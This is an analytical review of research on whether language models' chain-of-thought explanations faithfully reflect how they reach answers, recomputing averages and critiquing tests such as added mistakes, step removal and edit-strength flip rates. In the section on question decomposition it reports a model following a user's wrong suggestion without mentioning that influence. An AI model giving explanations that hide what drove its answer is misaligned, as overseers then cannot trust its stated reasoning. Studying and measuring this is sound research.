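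Increasing the number of sampled chains from 10 to 50 raised utility from 16.97 to 18.7 but had mixed effects on faithfulness. Counterfactual unfaithfulness rose from 3.81% to 6.49%, about the same as random selection with 10 chains. Yeo and colleagues call this harm slight and suggest that an explanation can be more faithful yet less useful for teaching a weaker model. However, the mistake flip rate improved from 61.24% to 68.40%, so it is unclear whether the extra samples reduced faithfulness.

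Some of these gaps may be noise, and the tables give no margins of error. For example, if the counterfactual test covered 300 questions, SEA-CoT would have failed on 11 and random selection on 19, a difference that chance could fairly easily produce.

Yeo and colleagues use the same SEA-CoT result, from the 70B model with ten chains, as the reference point in all three experiments. Dropping either term of the formula, using a smaller model and drawing more samples each raise the mistake flip rate, by 6.5 to 9.6 points. Each change may make the answer depend more on the explanation. It seems at least as likely that the shared reference score was low by chance, although random and most-probable selection also scored about 62. Repeated runs would have helped to settle this.

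### Four averages from one table

Yeo and colleagues describe their average in two ways. In the main text, it covers "the four qualities", which would give each test a quarter of the weight. In the caption to their results chart, it covers the "three axes" of robustness, faithfulness and utility, which would give each axis a third of the weight and each of the two faithfulness tests a sixth. They also write that they normalised every score to between 0 and 1, but they don't explain how.

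These choices can change which method scores highest. The averages below compare SEA-CoT with choosing by overlap alone. They are new calculations from the selection table, not figures that Yeo and colleagues published.

The simplest way to get scores between 0 and 1 is to divide by 100, after subtracting the paraphrase and counterfactual scores from 100 so that higher is always better:

- SEA-CoT: (0.988 + 0.962 + 0.612 + 0.170) / 4 = 0.683
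- Overlap only: (0.984 + 0.950 + 0.708 + 0.149) / 4 = 0.698

SEA-CoT scores highest on three of the four tests but ranks third of the five methods on the average. Its leads on those three tests add up to 3.7 points, less than the 9.6 points by which it trails on the mistake test. Entailment alone is one of the two methods with a higher average, at 0.689.

Another common way to normalise is to rescale each test so that the worst of the five rules gets 0 and the best gets 1. A narrow win can then count for as much as a wide one:

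- SEA-CoT: (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.750
- Overlap only: (0.927 + 0.559 + 1 + 0.590) / 4 = 0.769

Overlap alone still ranks first, but averaging by criterion reverses the order. SEA-CoT's faithfulness score is 0.5, the mean of 1 and 0, and overlap alone has a faithfulness score of 0.78, the mean of 0.559 and 1.

| How the average is worked out | SEA-CoT | Overlap only |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 100, average the four tests | 0.683 | 0.698 |
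| Divide by 100, average the three criteria | 0.648 | 0.654 |
| Rescale, average the four tests | 0.750 | 0.769 |
| Rescale, average the three criteria | 0.833 | 0.765 |

With the rescaled scores, which method ranks first depends mostly on the weight of the mistake test. If the other three tests share the remaining weight equally, SEA-CoT ranks first when the mistake test has less than about 24% of the total weight, and overlap alone ranks first when it has more. A plain average of the four tests gives the mistake test 25%, so overlap alone ranks first.

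Rescaling also makes the comparison between two rules depend on which other rules are in the table. Random selection sets the bottom of the scale for paraphrases and utility. If Yeo and colleagues had left it out, the raw scores for SEA-CoT and overlap selection would be the same, but overlap selection's four-test average would fall from 0.769 to 0.694. SEA-CoT would stay at 0.750 and come out ahead.

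Percentage leads depend even more on how the scores are scaled. On StrategyQA, SEA-CoT's four-test average is 2.7% higher than self-consistency's when the scores are divided by 100, and nearly 180% higher when they are rescaled. The lead of more than 75% on OpenBookQA therefore doesn't mean that the explanations were 75% better in any ordinary sense. A gap that large would be hard to get by dividing by 100, so Yeo and colleagues probably rescaled the scores in a similar way.

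Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that choices like these should be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. For explanations that highlight or rank parts of the input, they show that three existing faithfulness measures can put the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Another deletes those words and checks whether the model becomes less confident. If a film review contains both "great" and "superb", highlighting only "great" may do well on the first measure, because either word alone is enough for a positive prediction. It may do badly on the second, because "superb" is still there after "great" is deleted.

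Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful leaves open which comparisons matter and how to combine them, so they do not treat such disagreements as measurement errors. They apply this view to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse someone a loan. The rules and the purpose of the notice settle some of these choices but leave others open.

By that reasoning, someone who wants to train a small model on Llama-2's explanations has good reason to weight utility heavily and should prefer SEA-CoT. An auditor who wants to know whether the model relied on its stated reasons would put most weight on faithfulness, but the two faithfulness tests favour different rules. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) argues for using several tests, since no gold standard can settle such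 disagreements.

### Selecting for overlap, then testing for overlap

SEA-CoT has low counterfactual unfaithfulness, but its selection rule and the test both reward word overlap with the question, and no choice of weights can fix that. For example, GPT-4 altered the question about the squirrel's food to be about a bear. Suppose six chains give fish as the answer, and five of them mention the bear while the sixth contains only the statement that fish are rich in fat. Choosing a chain at random fails the test one time in six. Choosing by overlap rarely fails, because it usually picks a chain that mentions the bear. The model reaches its answer the same way in both cases, from the same chains and the same vote.

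The gain could still be real, because if the bear led the model to choose fish, an explanation that mentions the bear is more faithful than one that doesn't. But the rule would favour that explanation just as strongly if the bear had made no difference.

One example suggests that Yeo and colleagues valued closeness to the question for its own sake. Plain chain of thought correctly answered a StrategyQA question that mentions Amish cousins, but they criticise its explanation for leaving the cousins out, which they take as a sign of a weak connection to the question. That may be a fair complaint about clarity, but an explanation can omit a detail because the model didn't use it.

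The figures only partly support the suspicion that SEA-CoT gains from word matching. Overlap alone reduced counterfactual unfaithfulness from 6.44% with random selection to 5.04%, as expected. But entailment alone reduced it to 5.46%, although it doesn't count words. Drawing more samples raised unfaithfulness, even though it should help a rule that looks for overlap, since the best of 50 chains will usually share more words with the question than the best of 10. Unless these differences are noise, something besides word matching affected the scores.

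Siegel and colleagues' measures could help settle this, because they also count mentions of words that leave the answer unchanged. SEA-CoT's pass rate on the existing test was 96.2%, compared with 93.6% for random selection. Suppose, for example, that randomly selected explanations mention 40% of the words that had no effect. If SEA-CoT's explanations mention 60% of those words, they are mostly repeating more of the question, but if they also mention 40%, SEA-CoT is better at picking out the words that mattered.

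Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, built this idea into a training method. The method rewards the model for mentioning an inserted word that changed its answer and for leaving out one that didn't. They worried that the model might learn to copy large parts of the prompt, so they tracked the number of distinct words the explanation shared with the prompt, divided by the explanation's length. They also tracked length, in case the model learned to write less to be safe.

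They report finding neither shortcut. The correlation between a word's influence and its mention reached 0.691 on tasks left out of training, including StrategyQA. Similar checks on SEA-CoT would be easy to run, and comparing chains with equal overlap would show whether the entailment term selects better explanations or just more repetitive ones.

Judging mentions by meaning would also help. An explanation that refers to "a large animal preparing to hibernate" clearly takes account of the bear, but shares no words with the change. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, three of the four researchers behind the SEA-CoT study, later made this criticism of the test from Atanasova and colleagues themselves. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), they object that it checks only the wording, and they call existing perturbation tests "neither comprehensive nor correctly designed". Their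 alternative measures how much each of the model's internal states affects the answer and how much it affects the explanation, then scores how similar the two patterns are. This avoids counting words, but copying might still raise the score, because a copied word presumably depends on the internal states for the same word in the question.

### Six scores and seven sets of weights

A framework from May 2026 makes the choice of weights explicit. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, tested seven models on 975 questions and gave each model six separate scores:

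- Correctness: the share of right answers.
- Consistency: how often three runs give the same answer.
- Robustness: how often a right answer survives a rewording of the question.
- Logical coherence: how rarely one step of the reasoning contradicts the next, according to a small language model.
- Efficiency: correctness balanced against the length of the response.
- Stability: how similar the reasoning is in meaning from one run to the next.

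They then average the six scores under seven sets of weights for different uses. One set weights the six scores equally. The set for legal work gives 35% to logical coherence, and the set for small devices gives 50% to efficiency.

This assessment is broader than Yeo and colleagues', but it leaves out two of their three criteria, because none of its six scores measures whether the answer depended on the reasoning or whether the reasoning helps anyone. Both studies measure robustness, but this one measures robustness to the wording of the question, not of the explanation. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that their coherence score doesn't measure causal faithfulness. A high coherence score is also easy to get, because a one-sentence response has no steps to contradict each other and gets a perfect score. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 0.974 for coherence on StrategyQA while getting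 52.4% of the yes-or-no answers right, which is close to guessing.

In the first version of the paper, the weights made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 came second when accuracy had priority and fifth with the legal weights. Şenol and colleagues then corrected the way they extracted answers from the responses. They had been measuring consistency on the full text, so two runs could reach the same answer and still count as inconsistent. After the correction, the correlation between correctness and consistency rose from 0.16 to 0.93, and the rankings almost stopped moving. DeepSeek-V3 now comes second under six of the seven sets. With the weights for small devices, Gemini 2.5 Flash overtakes it by 0.662 to 0.657. (Şenol and colleagues also write that the top five models keep the same order under all seven sets, which their own results contradict.)

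The rankings barely change under seven sets of weights, largely because four of the scores mostly measure the same thing. Correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency all depend on the extracted answer, and the correlations between them range from 0.57 to 0.93. Equal weights therefore give two-thirds of the total to what is mostly one signal. Only logical coherence has no significant correlation with any other score. Because of this overlap, the stability of the rankings is weaker evidence for them than it may seem.

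In Yeo and colleagues' study, by contrast, the mistake test often gave higher scores to different explanations than the other three tests did. This makes reporting a range of weights much more informative. If they had published averages for several sets of weights, readers would have seen SEA-CoT and overlap-only selection swap places in the ranking.

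## Whether rewording the prompt makes the answer depend on the reasoning

If a model's answers barely depend on its reasoning, the simplest remedy would be to ask for the reasoning differently. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried two new prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, using 100 film reviews that it had to classify as positive or negative. One prompt made almost no difference. The other made the answers depend a little more on the reasoning, but the model also got many more of them wrong. They concluded that "Faithfulness cannot be prompted into existence." One model and one easy task are weak evidence for such a general claim, and earlier experiments with prompts had more mixed results.

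### Removing one step, or keeping only one

Basu and Chakraborty treat each sentence of a chain of thought as a step. They remove one step, show the model the rest, ask for the answer again, and repeat this for every step. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. They also show the model each step without the others, and sufficiency is the share of steps that lead to the original answer on their own. If every step did work that no other step could do, necessity would be high and sufficiency low, so they combine the two:

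score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

For the review "very, very slow", OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote five steps. Removing any one of them left the answer at "negative", and each step alone also led to "negative", so necessity was 0%, sufficiency was 100% and the score was 0. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps. Removing a step changed its answer in four of the nine cases (44%), and six of the steps (67%) were each enough on their own, which gives a score of 0.15.

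The review stays in the prompt during both tests. When the step about slowness is removed, the model can still read "very, very slow" in the review. In the sufficiency test, the prompt includes an instruction to answer based only on the one step, but it also includes the review. High sufficiency may therefore mean that the model could answer from the review alone, whatever the step was. DeepSeek had little need of the steps, since its accuracy on these reviews was about one point higher when it answered without reasoning.

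Low necessity also doesn't show that the reasoning as a whole did nothing. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Kimi-K2.5 got 2% right without reasoning and 96% with it, but removing a single step changed only 1.4% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and take it to mean that the content of the steps doesn't matter. The steps may instead overlap. If one sentence works out a subtotal and the next repeats it, the model can still finish the sum when either one is removed.

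Basu and Chakraborty respond to this objection by arguing that if a model had *k* separate routes to its answer, necessity could be at most 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on the reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But this gets the inequality backwards, because an upper limit of 1/*k* allows any necessity below it. Two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero if each suffices on its own.

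### What the two prompts changed

The first new prompt asked DeepSeek to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. Necessity was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% for the standard prompt. The second asked the model to break down the key indicators of sentiment one by one. Necessity was 20.6%, compared with 11.9%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

A difference of 1.3 points is too small to mean anything here. The standard prompt scored 14.1% in one comparison, 11.9% in the other, and 10.8% when Basu and Chakraborty ran it on 500 reviews. Because the baseline varies this much, the experiment can't distinguish no effect from an effect of a few points in either direction.

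Necessity is also measured as a share of steps, and the first prompt made the explanations longer, averaging 17.6 steps instead of 12.3. Multiplying the averages gives a rough count of 2.7 necessary steps per review, up from 1.7. Sufficiency fell from 96% to 89%, so the combined score would roughly triple, from 0.006 to 0.017. "No change" is therefore not the only way to describe the result, though both scores are tiny and I would not call either set of explanations faithful on this evidence.

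The second prompt had a clearer effect, but the effect is hard to interpret because accuracy also dropped. The model got 19 more reviews wrong than before. If necessity stayed at 11.9% for the other 81 and was 58% for those 19, that alone would produce the overall figure of 20.6%. This is quite possible, because a model whose reasoning led it to a wrong answer may switch back to the right one when a step is removed and it rereads the review.

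The second prompt's results could also come from errors in how the researchers read the answers. Their program took the last sentiment word in the response as the verdict, and a prompt that asks for indicators one by one makes responses more likely to end on an indicator. A similar mistake affected their results on news topics. Correcting it raised Claude Opus's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. The mistake had therefore lowered accuracy and raised necessity, as the second prompt did.

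Neither prompt in the experiment made most of the reasoning steps matter to the answer. On the same kind of reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88%, so the differences between models are far larger than the effect of either prompt. But Basu and Chakraborty tried only two prompts, on a task that DeepSeek could do without reasoning, and they acknowledge that other prompting strategies might produce different behaviour.

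### Smaller questions and better examples

Three years earlier, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They compared ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question into smaller ones. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes the smaller questions and their answers in one response. In factored decomposition, it answers each smaller question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the original question, then uses the answers to choose an option.

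They used one Anthropic model and 300 questions from each of four datasets, including OpenBookQA and StrategyQA. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake (high is better) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (high is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
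| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (low is better) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Chain-of-thought decomposition is the closer parallel to DeepSeek's new prompts, because it changes only the form of reasoning the prompt asks for. It tripled the effect of added mistakes while barely reducing accuracy, which is evidence against the claim that prompts can't make answers depend on reasoning. But it barely changed the effect of cutting the reasoning short, and it made the model more likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. The researchers never saw the model mention that influence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rate decomposition as more faithful than a chain of thought, but they do so by averaging rescaled scores equally, so the rating depends on that choice of weights.

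Factored decomposition did better on all three faithfulness tests, but it changes more than the wording. The user's suggestion can't affect the answer to a subquestion if the model never sees the suggestion while writing that answer. Controlling what the model can see may be more promising than asking it to reason more faithfully, though here it lowered accuracy by about four points.

Another approach is to show the model examples of faithful reasoning. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, collected reasoning from a model, scored its faithfulness by cutting it short, and put some of the best-scoring cases into the prompt. They tested eight ways of choosing examples on every combination of three models and three datasets. They report that the examples usually improved faithfulness but often reduced accuracy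 somewhat.

The paper's significance tests suggest a weaker conclusion. Of the 72 scores, 12 differed at the 5% level from those for a prompt with no examples. Only five differed from those for a prompt with example questions and answers but no reasoning, and two of those five were lower. Chance alone would produce three or four such differences. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having examples, whether or not they contain faithful reasoning.

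Ley and colleagues also tried fine-tuning. On LogiQA, training Llama-3-8B on only questions and answers raised its faithfulness score from 0.41 to 0.65, while training it on its best-scoring reasoning raised it only to 0.44. This raises doubts about the score, because it's hard to see why training without any reasoning would make a model's reasoning more truthful.

### When the model already knows the answer

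GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all three of Ley and colleagues' datasets, but its reasoning scored lower on each. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4 got 90% right and its reasoning scored 0.04, while GPT-3.5 got 64% right and its reasoning scored 0.30. As with Lanham and colleagues' results on OpenBookQA, GPT-4's low score may just mean the questions were easy.

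Basu and Chakraborty's own data support this. They wrote some reviews with a single clear cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. DeepSeek's necessity was 8% on the single-cue reviews and 28% on the conflicting ones. Changing the type of review had more than twice the effect of their more successful prompt.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied difficulty directly. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. It could respond in three ways:

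- Ignore the error and carry on to the right answer.
- Correct it openly, for example by writing "wait, the problem says 3, not 7".
- Propagate it, following the false step to a wrong answer.

A flip rate doesn't distinguish between the first two. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google. MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

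| Dataset | Accuracy before any edit | Ignored | Corrected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the dataset was for Gemma, the more often it followed the false step. The use of changed numbers on GSM8K and false statements elsewhere doesn't explain this pattern, because Gemma followed false statements on GSM8K only 6.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of edit were the same throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

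Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of edit. This probably understates how much the type of edit matters. On multi-step arithmetic, false statements propagated 18.6% of the time and changed numbers propagated 64.5% of the time, presumably because the next calculation uses the wrong number directly.

The split between "ignored" and "corrected" is also unreliable. A language model assigned those labels, and changing its instructions moved the share of ignored errors among the unpropagated cases from about 4% to 89%. Propagation is easier to recognise, and two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they checked. But they found that the automatic labels overcounted it on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, they put propagation at 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. The benchmarks stayed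 in the same order as under the automatic labels, but the gaps between them were smaller.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same general pattern, but a small DeepSeek model trained to reason did not. The DeepSeek model got only 38.5% of GSM8K questions right, yet it propagated just 5.1% of the errors. A model's training can evidently matter as much as how difficult the questions are for it.

Researchers can also vary what a model knows by asking the same questions in different languages. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, gave four small models a set of multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, which has far less training text. They replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and measured whether the probability of the original answer fell. On questions that mainly test knowledge, such as those on medicine and world religions, it fell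 for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba.

On questions that require working out, mostly mathematics, the average effect of the mistake hardly varied with how much text was available in the language. This fits the idea that a model uses its reasoning when it can't recall the answer. A model can't recall the answer to an unfamiliar sum in any language, so the reasoning matters in all of them.

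The models produced usable reasoning and answers for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and the usable Yoruba questions may not be typical of the rest. When Resck and colleagues kept only correct answers, the trend on knowledge questions halved and was no longer statistically significant, though the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions remained. When they cut the reasoning to its first third instead of adding a mistake, they found no significant trend on knowledge questions.

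They also found that models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident (a correlation of −0.97), but that confidence and reliance were almost uncorrelated among answers in the same language (−0.01). Low confidence in an answer is therefore not a sign that the model used its reasoning for that question. One reason may be that the researchers measured confidence after the model had reasoned, when it was nearly always close to certain, so the measure is a poor guide to what the model could answer beforehand.

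### Allowing for accuracy

Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. Bentham and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind this advice, arguing that higher accuracy doesn't in itself make a model's explanations less faithful. Their correction for a weak model's tendency to favour one answer letter doesn't solve this problem, because it makes accurate models look even less faithful by comparison.

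A more direct remedy is to compare prompts only on questions the model gets right under both. In the DeepSeek experiment, at least 71 of the 100 reviews must qualify, since the model got 95 right with one prompt and 76 with the other. If necessity still rose on those reviews, wrong answers could not explain the rise.

Even with that comparison, necessity would not measure faithfulness. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared a graded version of necessity, the average change in the answer's probability when one step is missing, with human labels from FaithCoT-Bench, where 69% of the explanations labelled unfaithful came with wrong answers. Given one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, the score ranked the faithful one higher only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

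Separating right answers from wrong ones did not help, since the score was no better than chance among wrong answers and the figure fell to 33% among right ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while one justifying an answer after the fact may depend more on the exact text. The human labels are also questionable, because annotators can't see how a model reached its answer. But if the labels are roughly right, a prompt that raises necessity could make the explanations worse.

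## Robustness and faithfulness compared at equal strengths of edit

If an edit to a model's reasoning doesn't affect the steps that lead to its answer, an unchanged answer is little evidence of whether the model used that reasoning. Asked an OpenBookQA question about bacon left too long on a hot stove top, a model reasoned that bacon is a type of meat, that it would overcook and that overcooking can lead to bacteria. It chose "it will be bacteria laden", though "it will become blackened" was a better choice. Changing "meat" to "vegetable" makes the first step false, but the later steps still lead to the same answer. A test that adds mistakes would still count the unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored its reasoning.

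Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, use this example to argue that researchers should rate the strength of an edit before deciding whether it should change the answer. A strong edit should change it, but a harmless one should not. The same scale works for edits to the question and to the reasoning. Like Parcalabescu and Frank, they think such tests measure self-consistency, which cannot establish faithfulness.

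### Four levels of strength

The rating depends on how much an edit interferes with the model's written reasoning and whether it shifts support from one answer option to another.

| Strength | What the edit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the meaning, or changes it without interfering with the reasoning | A question compares the mass of a litre of feathers with that of a litre of iron nails. The edit makes it two litres of nails. |
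| 1 | Might interfere with the reasoning, but removes no support for any option | The bacon reasoning still ends by choosing option B, but misquotes it as "it will be cooked perfectly". |
| 2 | Weakens, removes or reverses support for an option without clearly favouring another on the list | A question asks for the mass of 25 grams of salt in 1,000 grams of water. The edit makes it 500 grams of water, and 525 grams is not an option. |
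| 3 | Clearly shifts support to another option on the list | The reasoning describes a red giant star as large, cool and out of hydrogen. The edit makes it small, hot and newly supplied with hydrogen. |

One person rated the strength of the edits to 96 chains of thought and 96 questions, and a second person rated 18 of each. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for questions and 0.65 for reasoning. It fell to 0.19 for reasoning edits that the first person rated 1 or 2. The second person tended to rate those one level higher, so some edits at strength 3 may belong at 2.

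Le and colleagues then gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the same criteria and four rated examples for each dataset. They compared its ratings with the first person's on the 80 edits of each kind not used as examples. The Pearson correlation was 0.888 for reasoning edits and 0.885 for question edits.

Two simpler measures failed. Embedding distance, which converts each text to a list of numbers and measures how far apart the lists are, had correlations of −0.056 and −0.096. Change in surprisal, which measures how much more or less predictable the words became to GPT-2, had correlations of −0.283 and 0.066. The −0.283 comes mainly from paraphrases, which alter many words but have a strength of 0. Neither measure uses the question or the options when comparing two versions of the reasoning, so neither reflects that it doesn't matter here whether bacon is a vegetable.

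The judge's accuracy figures may be somewhat inflated. For this check, Le and colleagues combined several mistakes in some chains and paraphrased every step in others to get a wide range of edit strengths, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Each edited chain in the main experiment contained only one mistake, so the judge was probably less accurate there.

### The flip rate at each strength

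For edits of strength *s*, the flip rate is

FR(*s*) = edits of strength *s* that change the answer / all edits of strength *s*

FR(3) measures responsiveness and should be high. FR(0) measures robustness to harmless edits and should be low. The overall score is FR(3) − FR(0).

Suppose two teams test the same model by editing its reasoning, one using mostly weak edits and the other mostly strong ones.

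| Strength | Flip rate | First team: edits | First team: flips | Second team: edits | Second team: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 400 | 16 | 100 | 4 |
| 1 | 6% | 300 | 18 | 200 | 12 |
| 2 | 15% | 220 | 33 | 300 | 45 |
| 3 | 30% | 80 | 24 | 400 | 120 |
| All | | 1,000 | 91 | 1,000 | 181 |

If the teams ignore edit strength, they report flip rates of 9.1% and 18.1%, and the model looks twice as faithful in the second test. Both teams get the same overall score, 30 − 4 = 26 points, when they separate the strengths.

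Existing edits resemble the first team's. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with a mistake test, for which GPT-4o-mini added a mistake to one reasoning step at a time and left the others unchanged. Le and colleagues reused edited reasoning from that paper. The judge rated more than half of these edits 0 or 1 in every dataset, and for most models it rated fewer than 10% of them 3. In one chain, about wearing sandals in snow, the edit describes snow as "warm" and "very sticky", but in the next step the wearer's feet still get cold and wet.

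In their 2024 comparison of prompting methods, Yeo and colleagues controlled for the same problem more crudely, by keeping only mistakes that were supposed to change the answer.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, supports the concern about weak edits. It edited exam questions for 14 models, for example by changing "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". One of its scores averages the flip rate for edits that change clinical evidence with the share of answers that stay the same after harmless edits. This equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the flip rates for the two kinds of edit, so it is Le and colleagues' overall score on another scale.

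All 14 models scored between 0.50 and 0.54, but these scores don't show that the models failed to tell the two kinds of edit apart. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a good model would also have kept most of its answers and scored near 0.5. Xu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on how often the new reasoning doesn't mention the edit and the answer also stays the same, which happened in 73% of cases.

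### Editing the question and editing the reasoning

The main experiment used four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. It took 230 questions each from OpenBookQA, StrategyQA, ARC-Challenge (school science) and Sports (judging whether a statement about sport is plausible). Le and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a mistaken version of every question, to compare with the edited reasoning.

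Stronger edits generally changed more answers. At equal strength, edits to the question usually changed more answers than edits to the reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-8B changed its answer after 84% of strong question edits and 29% of strong reasoning edits. Harmless edits to the question often changed more than 20% of answers, while harmless edits to the reasoning changed almost none.

Much of this gap may come from the design. After an edit to one step of the reasoning, the prompt still contains the original question and all the other steps. After an edit to the question, nothing in the prompt preserves the original facts, because the model has to answer immediately, without reasoning. Flip rates were similar when Le and colleagues let the models write new reasoning first. The choice of questions also keeps flip rates low for reasoning edits. Tutek and colleagues measured flips only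 on questions that a model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought, so the model may not have needed the reasoning.

GPT-4o-mini was asked to add a mistake to the question, and the harmless edits include mistakes that left the original reasoning intact, so the 20% figure does not measure sensitivity to paraphrasing. Some of the resulting changes of answer are clear errors. When the litre of nails became two litres, one model switched from the correct answer to saying that the feathers had more mass.

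Other flips could come from unfaithful explanations. The judge rates an edit against the reasoning that the model wrote. If that reasoning left out the fact that decided the answer, an edit to that fact would look harmless to the judge but would still change the answer. FR(0) would then record the unfaithful explanation as poor robustness.

### Models that change places

The table gives the overall scores, FR(3) − FR(0), in percentage points.

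| Edit | Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Llama-3.2-3B | 70.7 | 45.2 | 96.0 | 37.5 |
| Reasoning | Mistral-7B | 36.2 | 45.9 | 23.2 | 55.2 |
| Reasoning | Phi-3-mini | 34.5 | 53.7 | 36.1 | 53.2 |
| Reasoning | Llama-3-8B | 24.7 | 34.7 | 47.2 | 50.1 |
| Question | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6 | 37.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| Question | Mistral-7B | 51.9 | 47.7 | 41.0 | 57.8 |
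| Question | Phi-3-mini | 63.3 | 59.1 | 43.5 | 53.2 |
| Question | Llama-3-8B | 68.5 | 53.0 | 60.9 | 42.3 |

On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-8B ranks last for reasoning edits and first for question edits. On Sports, Llama-3.2-3B goes from first to last. But Phi-3-mini ranks first on OpenBookQA for both kinds of edit, and all four models keep their ranks on StrategyQA.

Le and colleagues conclude that models can be compared fairly only under the same kind of edit. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which kind of edit should matter to a reader. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, reasoning edits test causal faithfulness, because they show whether the answer depends on the text. Question edits come closer to testing explanatory faithfulness, because they show whether the answer responds to new facts as the written reasoning implies it should, even if the answer doesn't depend on that reasoning.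 A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

An edit of strength 3 favours a particular new option, but FR(3) counts a switch to any option. Counting only switches to the favoured option would test more strictly whether the model followed the edit.

### Few strong edits, small models and familiar questions

The sample that Le and colleagues drew for rating had four to five edited chains per question. If that holds for all 230 questions, there are about 1,100 edited chains, so for a model with fewer than 10% strong edits, FR(3) is based on at most about 110 edits. With 100 independent edits, a flip rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine points. The real margin is probably wider, because edits to the same chain are not independent. Mistral-7B's two-point lead over Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, although the largest gaps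 in the table are far too wide to be noise.

FR(3) for reasoning edits might fall as models grow. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models and found that the smallest lost 50–60% of their accuracy, while larger ones lost much less.

The near-zero FR(0) may not carry over either. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested nine reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all of them could solve. Changes to the style of a model's own reasoning, not only errors, could make it harder for the model to get back to the right answer.

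The models may also have seen some of the questions in training. Le and colleagues suggest this as a reason why edits to Sports questions had so little effect on Llama-3.2-3B, which might have repeated memorised answers. But the same model changed its answer after at least 96% of strong edits to its reasoning, even though the question in the prompt was unchanged. It ought to have changed memorised answers less often. Both results would fit a model that tends to give the same answer to every sports question unless its reasoning supports a different one.

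### Random variation and sensitivity to wording

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that existing perturbation tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so an answer may change by chance after an edit. A missing comma can also change an answer, so the change may have nothing to do with the edit's meaning. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because a model can ignore the text and answer from its own knowledge.

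Their paper is an opinion piece without experiments, but others have measured sensitivity to wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 15–30% of questions received at least two different answers across several paraphrases. *perturber* (2026) shows that accuracy can hide this sensitivity. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers, but accuracy stayed almost the same because new errors and lucky corrections cancelled out.

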